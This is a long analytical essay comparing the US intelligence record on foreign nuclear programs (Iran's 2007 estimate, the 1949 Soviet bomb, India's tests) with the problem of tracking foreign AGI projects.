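# What the intelligence record on foreign nuclear programs suggests about tracking AGI projects

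## What do intelligence agencies estimate about a nuclear program, and why is AGI compared with one?

Since 1945, United States intelligence agencies have tried to judge which other countries are building nuclear weapons, how far along they are, and when they will have a bomb. Governments hide this work, so the agencies infer most of it from fragments such as a satellite photograph of a building, an intercepted message, a defector's account, or an odd purchase of equipment. Some of their judgments were right, but others badly overestimated or underestimated a country's progress.

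Officials and researchers now want the same agencies to track foreign projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, and an AGI project is an organized effort by a company or state to build it, whether openly or in secret. There is no track record of intelligence estimates for AGI projects, but there is one for nuclear programs, which resemble them in at least some respects. Both are technically hard and take years, and other governments badly want to know how they are progressing.

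### How an estimate comes about

Intelligence collectors run spies, satellites and listening stations, and analysts judge what the results mean. An intelligence estimate is a formal written judgment about something that nobody can know directly. The most authoritative American kind is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), which states the joint judgment of all US intelligence agencies.

The published part of the National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), a National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's nuclear work, begins by describing how such estimates are produced. A senior officer circulates terms of reference that set the questions, and one or more analysts write a draft. Representatives of the agencies then review it line by line and assign a level of confidence to each main judgment, while the clandestine service checks that the draft does not rely on sources it has withdrawn or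 seriously doubts. The heads of the agencies then approve the estimate. The process normally takes at least several months.

Some of the checks were new in 2007. According to *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013), a case study that RAND prepared for the CIA, agencies had weighted the sources differently in the 2002 estimate on Iraq. The Council therefore began requiring the main collecting agencies to submit a formal review of the strengths and weaknesses of their own material.

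### Five questions, and one estimate that answered them

A president usually wants to know how soon a country will get the bomb. Analysts have to break that into smaller questions: whether a weapons program exists, whether the country's leaders have decided to build a weapon, which technical route they would take, how far along they are, and when they will succeed. The 2007 estimate on Iran took a position on each, but its answers describe the country as the agencies saw it then, not as it is today.

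| Question | Answer in November 2007 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does a weapons program exist? | Iran halted it in fall 2003 and had not restarted it by mid-2007 | High on the halt, moderate on the absence of a restart |
| Have leaders decided to build a weapon? | Unknown, but Tehran was at least keeping the option open | Moderate to high on the open option |
| By which route? | Probably uranium enriched in centrifuges, at covert sites; enough plutonium not before about 2015 | Moderate on covert sites, high on plutonium |
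| How far along is it? | Not enough fissile material for a weapon; significant technical problems with the centrifuges | Moderate to high on the material, moderate on the problems |
| When could it succeed? | Enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon probably between 2010 and 2015; late 2009 possible but very unlikely | Moderate |

The confidence levels in the last column describe the quality of the evidence, while words such as "probably" describe how likely something is. For example, the National Intelligence Council judged with low confidence that Iran had probably imported at least some weapons-usable fissile material, which is the enriched uranium or plutonium that a nuclear weapon needs. The agencies thought this was more likely than not, but considered their evidence poor. They also did not all agree. The State Department's intelligence bureau considered Iran unlikely to manage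 enough enriched uranium before 2013, and the Department of Energy had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the entire weapons program.

The answer about whether the program existed caused the controversy. A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and covert uranium work, and left out the enrichment that Iran had declared as civilian. The agencies could therefore report a halt while Iran was installing centrifuges that might one day make bomb material. President Bush called the wording "eye-popping." Treverton argues that the drafters answered too narrow a question, because policymakers wanted to know how much to worry about Iranian nuclear activity of every kind. That seems right, and the difficulty is worse for AGI because there is no agreed test for it. The papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and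 colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, do not share a definition of AGI, and the editors did not ask them to. Before an agency could say whether a foreign company has an AGI project, it would have to decide whether the company's stated aim is enough or whether its models must already be able to do certain things.

### What a state can do and what it has decided to do

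Capability is what a state is able to build, and intention is what its leaders have decided to build. Intention is harder to estimate. Enrichment plants and trained engineers accumulate slowly, and satellites can photograph the plants, but a decision may be known only to a few people, who can quickly reverse it. Dual-use technology, which serves both civilian and weapons purposes, adds to the difficulty because a plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for a bomb. The National Intelligence Council looked ten years ahead in its Iran estimate and conceded that this time frame is better suited to estimating capabilities than intentions.

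The agencies' May 2005 assessment of Iran supports this. They had high confidence then that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In 2007 they had high confidence that Iran had stopped its weapons program in fall 2003, about a year and a half before the earlier assessment. Their judgment of Iran's capability hardly changed. In 2005 they thought a weapon unlikely before the early to mid-2010s, and in 2007 they gave 2010 to 2015 for the uranium. Their judgment of its intentions also changed very late. According to Treverton, the June 2007 draft still reached essentially the same conclusions as the 2005 assessment, and the team then reevaluated it because of new information. One pair of estimates doesn't prove much, but these two fit what one would expect if intentions are both harder to see and quicker to change.

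Analysts underestimate a program when they miss it or judge it smaller or slower than it is, and overestimate when they judge a program larger or faster than it is or report one that doesn't exist. An underestimate leaves a government unprepared, while an overestimate can push it into an unnecessary arms race or war. It is difficult to guard against both errors with the same evidence, because analysts who accept weaker signs of a program will miss fewer real ones but report more that don't exist.

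Indications and warning is the part of intelligence work that deals directly with surprise. Analysts list signs that should precede an event, such as digging at a test site, and watch for them so they can alert leaders in time. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, give four reasons why this fails. The adversary may practice deception, as Russia did when it disguised its preparations to invade Ukraine in 2022 as exercises. Observers may see the signs but dismiss them because they assume the event won't happen. US analysts detected a Communist buildup before the Tet Offensive of 1968 but did not expect a major attack during the holiday. Leaders may be occupied with something more pressing. Finally, the evidence may be split among offices that don't share it. Only deception is the adversary's doing, so better spying would not by itself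 remove the other three problems.

### From ore to bomb, and from chips to model

To build a first bomb, a state starts with uranium ore, which mills concentrate into a powder. It can then enrich the uranium by spinning it as a gas in long rows of centrifuges, which raises the share of the isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction from under one percent to around 90 percent. Or it can irradiate uranium in a reactor, which turns some of it into plutonium, and then separate the plutonium chemically from the spent fuel. This fissile material is the hardest part of a weapon to make, which is why the 2007 estimate put a date on Iran's uranium and not on a finished bomb. Engineers must also design a device that will make the material explode. Most states have then tested one, but a test is not strictly necessary. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested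 that design.

To build a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models of its day, a developer needs many thousands of specialized chips to supply compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models), a data center to hold them and a great deal of electricity. It also needs data and skilled researchers. Miles Brundage, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, describes two main stages of training. The model first learns language and general knowledge from large swaths of the internet, and then learns to solve harder and harder problems by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The developer tests the result, often giving outside testers only days or weeks, and releases it or keeps it for its own use. Brundage thinks the leading companies are far from ready to stop a sophisticated state from stealing their work. A state that stole a finished model would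 skip nearly all of these steps, though it would still need compute to run and adapt it. The Iran analysts faced a similar problem, since they could not rule out that Tehran had bought fissile material, or a whole weapon, abroad.

### Who compares AGI with the bomb, and why

People compare AGI with nuclear weapons in different ways. Some compare how they might be built. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked how anyone could tell when AGI was a "Manhattan Project" away, meaning that the theory was clear enough for a crash program like the one behind the first atomic bomb to shorten the wait greatly. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended such a program for AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). Others compare their effects. In remarks at the Amazon Web Services Summit, CIA director Ratcliffe (2026) said it would not be misplaced to call the capabilities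 of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons." His comparison is about power and gives no reason to think that a foreign AGI project would be easy or hard to detect in advance.

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) makes a clearer case for caring about detection. In this testimony to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND asked the senators to imagine a laboratory announcing a model that could do the work of a million top programmers at the touch of a button. His first problem was the "wonder weapon," a decisive capability that emerges suddenly, such as a system so good at finding holes in an enemy's cyberdefenses that a single strike would leave the enemy unable to strike back. If AGI works like that, a few months' warning could matter enormously. Mitre also said that what rivals believe about each other's progress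 may matter as much as the progress itself, in which case overestimating a rival's progress can do harm.

Another of his five problems pulls the other way. History suggests, he said, that adopting a new technology well counts for more than being first to the breakthrough. On that view the date on which a rival first gets AGI is less important than how fast its army and economy take it up, and an agency that watched only for the breakthrough would be watching the wrong thing. (His remaining two problems, nonexperts who gain the means to build dangerous weapons and AI systems that act on their own, have less to do with foreign projects.)

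The CIA has voiced a similar worry about being surprised. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, told The Washington Times (2025) that it was "still unclear" when AGI might arrive but that it could be "a true game changer." The newspaper described preventing technological surprise as key to the agency's preparations. Ellis also conceded that US intelligence had not watched technological and economic targets well enough in the past. In September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*, he said the agency needs different targets because private companies now hold much of the relevant information.

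Mitre's nuclear parallel was the arms race, not the tracking of weapons, and Ellis drew none in either of those appearances. The intelligence record is relevant because both men fear that a rival will build AGI first and that Washington will find out late. The questions asked about nuclear programs also carry over fairly naturally to AGI. SCSP (2025), a Washington think tank, compared the American and Chinese paths to AGI on technical progress, national ambition and infrastructure, which are close to capability, intention and the supply of inputs.

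The Modern War Institute at West Point has published a serious objection to the analogy. Superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every field, is unlikely to produce a signal like the radioactive debris from the 1949 Soviet test, which aircraft collected with paper filters. Neither side may know when the other has achieved superintelligence, and recognition may come gradually. Sarah Kreps makes a related point in her chapter for Kreps and colleagues, that nuclear systems were hardware outsiders could see and count, whereas progress in AI lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters.

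This objection matters less than it might appear to for the years before a project succeeds. Analysts have to ask whether a program exists, what its leaders want and how far it has got long before any explosion, and the paper filters only helped confirm the Soviet test afterwards, not predict it. Kreps herself thinks that tracking compute and electricity use could give outsiders something to check. The objection is stronger when it comes to learning from mistakes. Nuclear analysts eventually found out whether they had been right, because a country tested a bomb or inspectors visited its buildings. Analysts tracking AGI may never find out. Participants in a 2025 forum at the US Capitol, which the Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarized, thought benchmark scores were a poor measure of strategic risk and preferred to ask what systems can do, such as whether they can automate a substantial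 part of research and development. An estimate framed that way could at least turn out wrong, though people would probably still argue about whether it had.

Writers on intelligence usually cite cases where the answer later became public. In 1949 the agencies knew that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb but expected it later than it came. In 1998 they knew that India could set off a nuclear device, because it had done so in 1974, but they missed its decision to test again and its preparations for the test. Both were underestimates, but the first was a mistake about pace and the second a mistake about intention and warning, and fixing one would not have fixed the other. The 2002 estimate on Iraq was an overestimate, because the weapons programs it described no longer existed. Langan Riekhof and Lin likewise place the three cases under different kinds of surprise, although their heading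 for India, a new or newly acquired capability, doesn't fit well with the 1974 explosion. Someone who studied only the Soviet and Indian cases would conclude that agencies should sound the alarm sooner, which would have been the wrong advice in 2002.

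## Why did the Soviet test of 1949 come as a surprise?

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, at a site in Kazakhstan. American analysts had repeatedly told the government when to expect it, but their dates were wrong and became less accurate as the test approached.

The Office of Reports and Estimates, which became part of the CIA when the agency opened in 1947, was responsible for setting those dates. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) goes through the office's judgments in order. Burr's (2009) introduction to a collection of declassified documents on the test adds an interagency assessment from July 1949.

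| Date of the estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Some time between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 13 July 1949 | Mid-1950, or mid-1951 if the Soviets used only one method of making fissile material | Mid-1953 |
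| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

Steury remarks that the projections became more precise and less accurate. The first gave a range that began only months after the actual test. In December 1947, the analysts wrote that they could not estimate a probable date. In July 1948, the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a memorandum from the agency's director to President Truman, reported that nothing received since December required a change in the argument. Yet it now gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, almost four years too late, and called a bomb by mid-1950 only "remotely possible."

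The director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, defended this record before a congressional committee in October 1949. According to Burr, he spoke of an "error of a few months" and denied that the test had been a surprise. He was counting from the earliest date, but the committee's chairman, Senator Brian McMahon, read out the most probable date, and a Republican colleague called it a "very bad mis-estimate." The senators had the better case, because a president who hears that 1950 is remotely possible and 1953 is likely will plan for 1953. The test also came about ten months before even the earliest date.

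People outside the agency did little better. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects their forecasts. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that another country would need about five years, which pointed to 1951. Arthur Compton, who had directed the wartime reactor laboratory in Chicago, said in 1948 that the Soviets would need at least four more years and that he wouldn't be surprised if they had no bomb before 1970. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, told the Senate in November 1945 that a secret Soviet effort would probably take 15 to 20 years.

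Gordin notes that people with more access to secrets tended to predict later dates. Unlike most commentators, Groves knew that the United States and its allies had cornered most of the world's known uranium. Gordin also notes that forecasters said "five years" in 1945 and were still saying it in 1947 and 1949, often without making clear whether they meant a working reactor, a test or a stockpile. The CIA told Truman that it was predicting the completion of a first bomb, so vagueness doesn't explain its mistake.

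### Estimating a bomb from its ingredients

Many of the analysts were physicists and engineers who had worked in the intelligence section of the Manhattan Project. They hoped to follow the Soviet program through published research, with some help from spies, but Soviet secrecy soon made this impossible. By March 1948, CIA officers in the field were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out of the country.

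Soviet officials also hid their nuclear facilities. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* describes nuclear cities that appeared on no map and code names for uranium such as "lead" and "tar." Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, wanted to put the plutonium complex beside a lake so that it wouldn't need cooling towers, whose steam might reveal it. According to Gordin, the United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union.

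The analysts therefore made an input-based estimate, which infers a program's progress from its supply of something essential. Uranium was the obvious choice because geologists thought they could measure how much of it a country had. The United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore, which was 50 percent or more uranium, while the Soviets had to use ore that was often only 1 or 2 percent uranium. An Anglo-American body, the Combined Development Trust, had taken control of foreign supplies, mostly in the Belgian Congo. Gordin puts its share at 97 percent of the world's known uranium.

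From April 1946 Western governments also restricted exports of equipment that might help the Soviets process uranium, and the analysts assumed that the controls were working. In March 1948 they judged that Soviet atomic plants were running close to capacity because laboratory equipment was short. In *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, a memoir of his work as one of the analysts, Lowenhaupt recalls that the controls stopped a Soviet order for vacuum pumps. But he doesn't know whether the controls slowed the program at all, and he thinks they pushed Soviet industry into making more kinds of its own equipment.

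To estimate a date from these shortages, the analysts used the Manhattan Project as a timetable. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at most a very small pilot reactor, like the first American one, which started on 2 December 1942. Treating the American pace from that point as the worst case, they concluded that the Soviets could have a bomb in January 1950 at the earliest. The first American bomb exploded on 16 July 1945, about 31 months after the reactor started, and 31 months from the beginning of June 1947 is January 1950.

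The starting point was wrong, however. Lowenhaupt writes that the first Soviet reactor started on Christmas Day 1946, about six months before the analysts thought. Adding the American interval to that date gives early August 1949, three weeks before the actual test. The close match is partly luck, because the two programs faced different obstacles, but the American pace was clearly a reasonable guess at the Soviet one. The analysts used it only for the earliest date. They thought it much more likely that the Soviets, with poor ore and backward industry, would need years longer, so they arrived at 1953.

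### Thirty tons of calcium a month

The Americans also had evidence that the program was large and moving quickly. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from the enormous chemical works at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, told the Americans in Berlin that the plant had begun to make 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day and send it to the Soviet Union. Chemists can use calcium to separate uranium metal from its compounds, and American-type plutonium reactors ran on uranium metal.

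By mid-January 1947 other sources had confirmed the story and added that the Soviets wanted 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. (Steury describes the 30 tons as shipments, but Lowenhaupt, who was there, gives it as a Soviet requirement.) American firms made three to five tons a year for purposes other than atomic energy. But German industry had used about 5 tons a month for radio tubes during the war, and some 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railroad bearings, so the quantity alone did not prove much. The purity was much stronger evidence, because even a trace of boron in reactor fuel absorbs the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going, and makers of radio tubes and bearings did not need distilled calcium.

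A source inside the plant then supplied a record showing that three rail cars of calcium had left on 26 July 1947 for Elektrostal, a town near Moscow where German specialists were making uranium metal. Lowenhaupt writes in an earlier article, *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, that 30 tons of calcium was enough to make 60 tons of uranium metal. The Soviets were thus preparing to make up to 60 tons of uranium a month, or 720 tons a year.

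In their report of 1 June 1947, the analysts read the calcium orders as a sign that the Soviets were building two plutonium-producing reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts. But they believed that the Soviets had only 514 tons of uranium oxide on hand and another 2,200 tons of uranium in reserve. At 60 tons a month, the oxide would last less than nine months and the entire supply less than four years. Either the Soviets were building plants for ore they did not have, or they had more ore than the analysts thought. The analysts kept their ore estimate and wrote that the known reserves could not support a project of that size, and that the program was "not proceeding well." Lowenhaupt later complained of hubris, because nobody had considered that the Soviets might know what they were doing and that the American ore estimate might be too low.

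There were some reasons to discount the calcium. The figure of 30 tons a month was for orders, not deliveries, and the CIA later told Truman it had learned that the highest Soviet authority was seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. The ore figure also came from geological surveys, which made it look like hard science, but the surveys dated from before the war, when industry used uranium mainly to make a yellow pigment and few people had prospected for it. Uranium later turned out to be fairly plentiful. By 1946 the Soviets were exploiting poor but usable deposits in the Urals. The analysts had no direct evidence of these deposits, although they knew that a former director of the Joachimsthal mines in Czechoslovakia was looking for uranium for the Soviets near Tashkent.

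American analysts eventually raised their estimate of Soviet uranium reserves. In a July 1948 memorandum, the CIA told Truman that its earlier figures had been too low, and it increased the number of bombs it expected the Soviets to build. It now estimated that they could have at most 20 bombs by 1955 if the first came in 1953, or 50 if the first came in 1950. It did not change its estimate of when the first bomb would be built.

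That makes some sense, but it undermines the original argument, because ore limits the size of an arsenal much more than it delays the first weapon. In mid-1949 the analysts assumed that each ton of uranium put through a reactor would yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms, so 15 to 30 tons of spent fuel would have been enough for another like it. The analysts also allowed about 100 tons to fill a reactor as large as those at Hanford, the American plutonium works. The 514 tons of oxide they had credited to the Soviets two years earlier would have been more than enough for both. Even by their own figures, a shortage of ore was a weak reason to expect the first bomb as late as 1953. Steury nevertheless thinks the Soviet Union's supposed isolation from foreign supplies probably accounts for the late date, and British intelligence relied mainly on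 the uranium shortage when it forecast a bomb by January 1951.

In mid-1949, the uranium estimates based on calcium and on ore still didn't match. The Soviets had by then stockpiled 680 tons of distilled calcium, enough to make 1,500 tons of uranium, while the ore estimate gave 850 tons as probable and 1,320 as possible. The analysts settled on a single large reactor, moderated by either graphite or heavy water. The first Soviet production reactor was smaller, at 100 megawatts, but Lowenhaupt thinks the estimates of quantity were not too bad.

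The orders to Bitterfeld also contained a clue to the timing. In November 1946 the Soviets sent the German plant limits on impurities taken straight from theory, and in February 1947 they replaced these limits with much more realistic ones. They had started their first reactor in between and could now measure the effects of impurities. The analysts noticed the change but attributed it to experiments with a partial mock-up of a reactor. They had detailed records of the Soviet orders but very little information about what was happening in Moscow.

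### What a second country can skip

The Soviets did not need all the time that the Americans had taken. They knew that a bomb would explode, which nobody had known for certain before July 1945. They also had a general account of the project, published by the US government in 1945, and they had recruited German specialists and had spies inside the Manhattan Project. Steury lists all of these among the things that the analysts failed to allow for. In July 1950, CIA analysts still did not believe that spying on the project had helped the Soviets, even though Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed the Soviets information from Los Alamos, had already been arrested.

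Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two, although historians still argue about how much it mattered. If he is right, the Soviets would have tested in 1950 or 1951 without the spies. That is within the range the analysts gave in 1946 but still about two or three years before their most probable date, so espionage explains at most part of the error.

Gordin thinks everyone overlooked Stalin's influence. In his account, the worst delays came from the shortage of uranium and the ruined economy, as Groves had predicted, and not from the physics. But Groves judged what that economy could do under normal conditions, while Stalin could force it to build a bomb at the expense of a hungry population and seize factories in Central and Eastern Europe. In late 1947, more than 20,000 prisoners were working at the site of the plutonium complex. The analysts misjudged what the Soviet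 economy could do because they misjudged how badly Stalin wanted the bomb.

The CIA also did not know that the Soviets had chosen graphite for making their plutonium, which was an important gap. A plutonium reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down, and the choice at the time was between heavy water and very pure graphite. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, Kurchatov told Stalin in 1946 that they would use graphite because it was quicker. The CIA did know that the Soviets could make heavy water on a large scale. Lowenhaupt finds it odd in hindsight that the CIA missed the choice of graphite, because a heavy-water reactor tolerates less pure fuel, so the purity of the Bitterfeld calcium should have pointed to graphite.

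The test may have come as a surprise partly because the agencies followed the people they could trace. They could trace the German scientists through letters home, and one group of those Germans worked on heavy water. But the Soviets kept the Germans away from work directly related to making weapons.

### Detection after the fact

In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that continuous monitoring of radioactivity in the upper atmosphere might be the only way to discover a foreign test. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* quotes his proposal and notes that monitors had picked up fallout from American tests thousands of miles away, but had known when to look. In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then Army chief of staff, gave the job to the air force, and by the spring of 1949 an interim system was working routinely. Intelligence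 on the German scientists had helped persuade the air force to start looking before anyone expected a test.

On 3 September 1949 a weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska carrying special filters, and technicians who checked them with a Geiger counter found traces of radioactivity. It was the detection system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 had all had natural causes. The air force sent up more planes, the British collected samples north of Scotland, and the navy analyzed rainwater from Alaska and Washington, D.C.

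Radiochemists then separated the debris into its elements. The products of nuclear fission decay at different known rates, so their proportions show how long ago they formed. A Los Alamos team concluded that the fission products in this sample were probably no more than a month old, which ruled out debris from earlier American tests. Air force specialists could also tell that the bomb had used plutonium. Meteorologists traced the air's path backward and placed the explosion between 27 and 29 August. Truman announced the explosion on 23 September.

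The detection was impressive, but it came only after the test, and at first it did not change the estimates. On 20 September, 17 days after the flight, the Office of Reports and Estimates issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Stalin's government had intended to keep the test secret, so without the filters, analysts might have repeated that date for months or years before learning it was wrong.

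### Who or what was to blame?

A month after the test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained to Hillenkoetter of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence." He meant the ore estimates, which rested entirely on geology. Steury takes him to be blaming analysis rather than the collection of information, and suggests that the analysts, as scientists, may have been uncomfortable with reports from covert sources. Burr goes further, writing that the office failed to consider the calcium reports.

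Too much confidence in the ore figure explains the mistake better than distrust of the source. The June 1947 report discussed the calcium and drew the right conclusion about reactors from it, but then set that conclusion aside in favor of the ore figure. Analysts later had an American laboratory test samples of the calcium. In 1948 they and the British even prepared to sabotage it with a form of boron that absorbs neutrons especially well, but their agent at Bitterfeld feared discovery and refused to add enough. People who distrusted the source would hardly have gone to so much trouble.

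Another possibility is that the CIA was preoccupied with the Berlin blockade and a possible communist election victory in Italy, which seemed more urgent. Its Office of Reports and Estimates wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb. This may help explain why nobody senior asked why the two uranium figures disagreed, but it can't explain the mistake itself, because specialists like Lowenhaupt were working on the problem throughout.

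Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, a column on historical documents, emphasizes American contempt for Soviet industry. In May and June 1945 Groves consulted the companies that had built his plants. An executive at the chemical firm DuPont told him that Soviet mechanics had let the machinery in a Moscow ammonia plant "pound itself to death." DuPont's president thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build something like Hanford, even with the basic plans. A vice president of Union Carbide thought they would need at least ten to build a plant that enriched uranium by gas diffusion. The DuPont president's estimate was reasonable, since it pointed to 1949 or 1950 at the earliest. Union Carbide's was irrelevant to the first Soviet bomb, which used plutonium. Groves nevertheless grew more confident in his long forecast with each executive he consulted. Houghton calls his mistake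 mirror-imaging, which means assuming that an adversary will do things the way one did.

In a later book, *The Nuclear Spies* (2019), Houghton mainly blamed the way atomic intelligence was organized. Groves had run it during the war, and his teams had established that Nazi Germany was nowhere near a bomb. After the war the government spread the work among competing agencies that shared little. *Book Review Roundtable* (Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues), a discussion of the book, questions this explanation. In it, Timothy McDonnell argues that the difference was access. The Americans became sure about Germany only when invading armies gave them access to its scientists and laboratories, which was not possible in the Soviet Union. Joshua Rovner adds that central control could have helped only if someone in the government already had a better estimate, and Houghton's own evidence suggests that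 nobody did.

Nancy Gallagher thinks the problem after 1945 was closer to the opposite of the one Houghton describes, in that too few people decided what it was acceptable to think. Several scientists and diplomats had predicted in 1945 that the Soviets could test a bomb by 1949. Many scientists also wanted international control of atomic energy. Officials who hoped to keep the American monopoly, including Groves, excluded people with such views from positions of influence.

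The reviewers seem right about centralization, and the calcium affair supports them. Lowenhaupt's section moved from the Manhattan Project to the new intelligence organization as a unit, so some of Groves's wartime staff were still doing this work in 1947. They had the calcium and ore figures in the same report, and better coordination would not have helped them choose between the two. But Gallagher's own explanation also has limits. Bethe and Seitz's estimate was closer than the CIA's most probable date but still late, and Robert Oppenheimer, who had led Los Alamos, wrote in 1948 that the Soviets would not have a bomb for a long time. More outside scientists would have given the government a wider range of opinion, and perhaps a most probable date around 1951.

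### From uranium to chips

Gordin compares these forecasts with attempts to predict AGI, and he thinks the Americans of the 1940s had the easier task. They were watching one adversary try to build something they had already built. For AGI there is no finished project to use as a timetable. If one country builds AGI first, its rivals might take less time even if they steal nothing, because they will know it is possible. They may also have started earlier than anyone outside realizes, and in 1947 an error of only six months in the estimated start date was enough to push the earliest forecast date past the actual test.

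Setting an upper limit on a foreign AGI project's progress from its supply of AI chips is a closer parallel to the uranium estimate. Uranium did hold the Soviets back, but the analysts went wrong because they did not know how much the Soviets had or how well they could use poor ore. An analyst who counts chips likewise needs to know how many a foreign developer has, including any it smuggled, made at home or rented abroad, and how efficiently it uses them. That efficiency can change whenever its researchers find a better way to train a model, which is why the progress of the Chinese company DeepSeek under American chip controls caused so much argument. The limit is useful if an agency knows both quantities well, but it could be badly wrong if the agency is guessing at either.

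The chip analyst is worse off in one respect, because the Americans knew from their own bombs roughly how much plutonium a weapon needed, whereas nobody knows how much compute AGI needs. A chip count might show that one country has far more compute than another without showing when either will build AGI. A chip shortage might also do less to delay the first system than to limit how many copies a country could run afterward, much as the ore supply affected the number of Soviet bombs more than the date of the first.

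When two estimates conflict, analysts could at least re-examine both. Suppose a foreign company orders power and cooling equipment for a data center several times larger than its known chips could fill. The company may have overbuilt, or it may be waiting for chips that never arrive. But it may also have chips that analysts don't know about, just as the Soviets had ore for their uranium plants when analysts in 1947 assumed they didn't.

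## Why were India's preparations missed in 1998?

India first tested a nuclear device in May 1974 and tested again in May 1998, surprising the United States both times. In late 1995, American satellites did detect preparations for a test at the same site, Pokhran in the Rajasthan desert. Washington protested, and no test followed. But American officials had shown the Indians a satellite photograph as part of the protest, which helps explain why the United States missed the preparations in 1998.

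Analysts had misjudged the pace of the Soviet program, but with India they struggled to judge intentions. By 1972 they thought India could test a device within a year of deciding to, but they didn't know whether its leaders had made that decision.

### The first test, 1974

In 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes assessments for the British government, promised policymakers six months' warning of an Indian test in the atmosphere and more for a full-scale underground one. According to *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a study of American, British and West German intelligence on India and Argentina, the committee added that if India only wanted to show it could explode a device, it could do so at short notice and probably conceal the preparations for some time. India did roughly that on 18 May 1974, with an underground explosion that it called peaceful, and the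 British gave no warning. The committee's caveat was accurate, but it was the part of the assessment that a minister was least likely to act on, as with the CIA's "remotely possible" Soviet bomb of 1950.

In late 1971 and early 1972, secret sources told the United States that India was about to test a nuclear device. Their reports were consistent enough that the State Department's intelligence bureau reviewed the question. Its analysts wrote in January 1972 that India could easily test in an abandoned mine or another site that would be hard to discover. They added that the United States was giving the subject only modest priority, so a determined effort to hide the preparations "may well succeed."

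The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a collection of declassified documents, describes later leads. In June 1972 a Japanese diplomat, Ryohei Murata, told the Americans that India had decided to conduct a test in the Thar Desert in Rajasthan. He was right about the place, and India's atomic energy commission had begun work on the components only weeks before. American officials discounted his report because it was not the Japanese foreign ministry's official view. In April 1973 John Pinajian, who represented the US Atomic Energy Commission in India, noticed that Indian nuclear officials were keeping him away from people and buildings he needed for an approved experiment, and he suspected that they were preparing a test. But on 18 January 1974, four months before the explosion, the embassy in New Delhi judged an early test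 less likely than in previous years because the Indian economy was in trouble.

In August 1972, US intelligence agencies issued a special estimate that put the chances of an Indian test in the next several years at "roughly even." The staff who reviewed the failure to predict India's May 1974 test called this waffling in July 1974 and thought the evidence had supported 60-to-40 odds that India would decide to test. The ten-point difference probably wouldn't have mattered much. The drop in reporting on the subject during the 20 months before the test did more damage.

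That review, the Intelligence Community Staff's *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* (1974), blamed low priority and poor contact between analysts and the people who collected information. Each office tended to assume that another was responsible for finding hard evidence of India's intentions. Analysts had also spent more effort on India's capabilities than on its intentions. They had requested satellite photographs, apparently including some of the Thar Desert, but never asked the photographic interpretation center to examine them.

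The agencies were partly following their leaders in giving India little attention. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, ordered a study of a possible Indian test in July 1972, but the finished study sat on his desk. *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) summarizes a January 1975 memo that lists at least nine actions the agencies took in response to the post-mortem on India and others. But a review in October 1976 found that the recommendations on India had had little impact.

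### Caught in 1995

Prime Minister Narasimha Rao authorized preparations for a second test in 1995. American satellites photographed workers at Pokhran clearing debris from a shaft 328 feet deep, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *India Reignites Atomic Debate*. This time analysts were watching, but they had trouble interpreting what they saw. In December emails published in Burr (2013), staff at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency discussed the cables that would carry measurements out of the test hole. The cables seemed to change shape from one day to the next, perhaps only because the satellite had photographed them from another angle, and one email described the pictures as "clear as mud."

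US intelligence had seen enough to worry the White House. Ambassador Frank Wisner showed Prime Minister Rao's principal secretary a satellite photograph of the site and warned him that a test would backfire on India. President Clinton telephoned Rao, who told him that India would act responsibly. The New York Times published the story on 15 December 1995, after its reporter followed up a lead from an expert outside the government.

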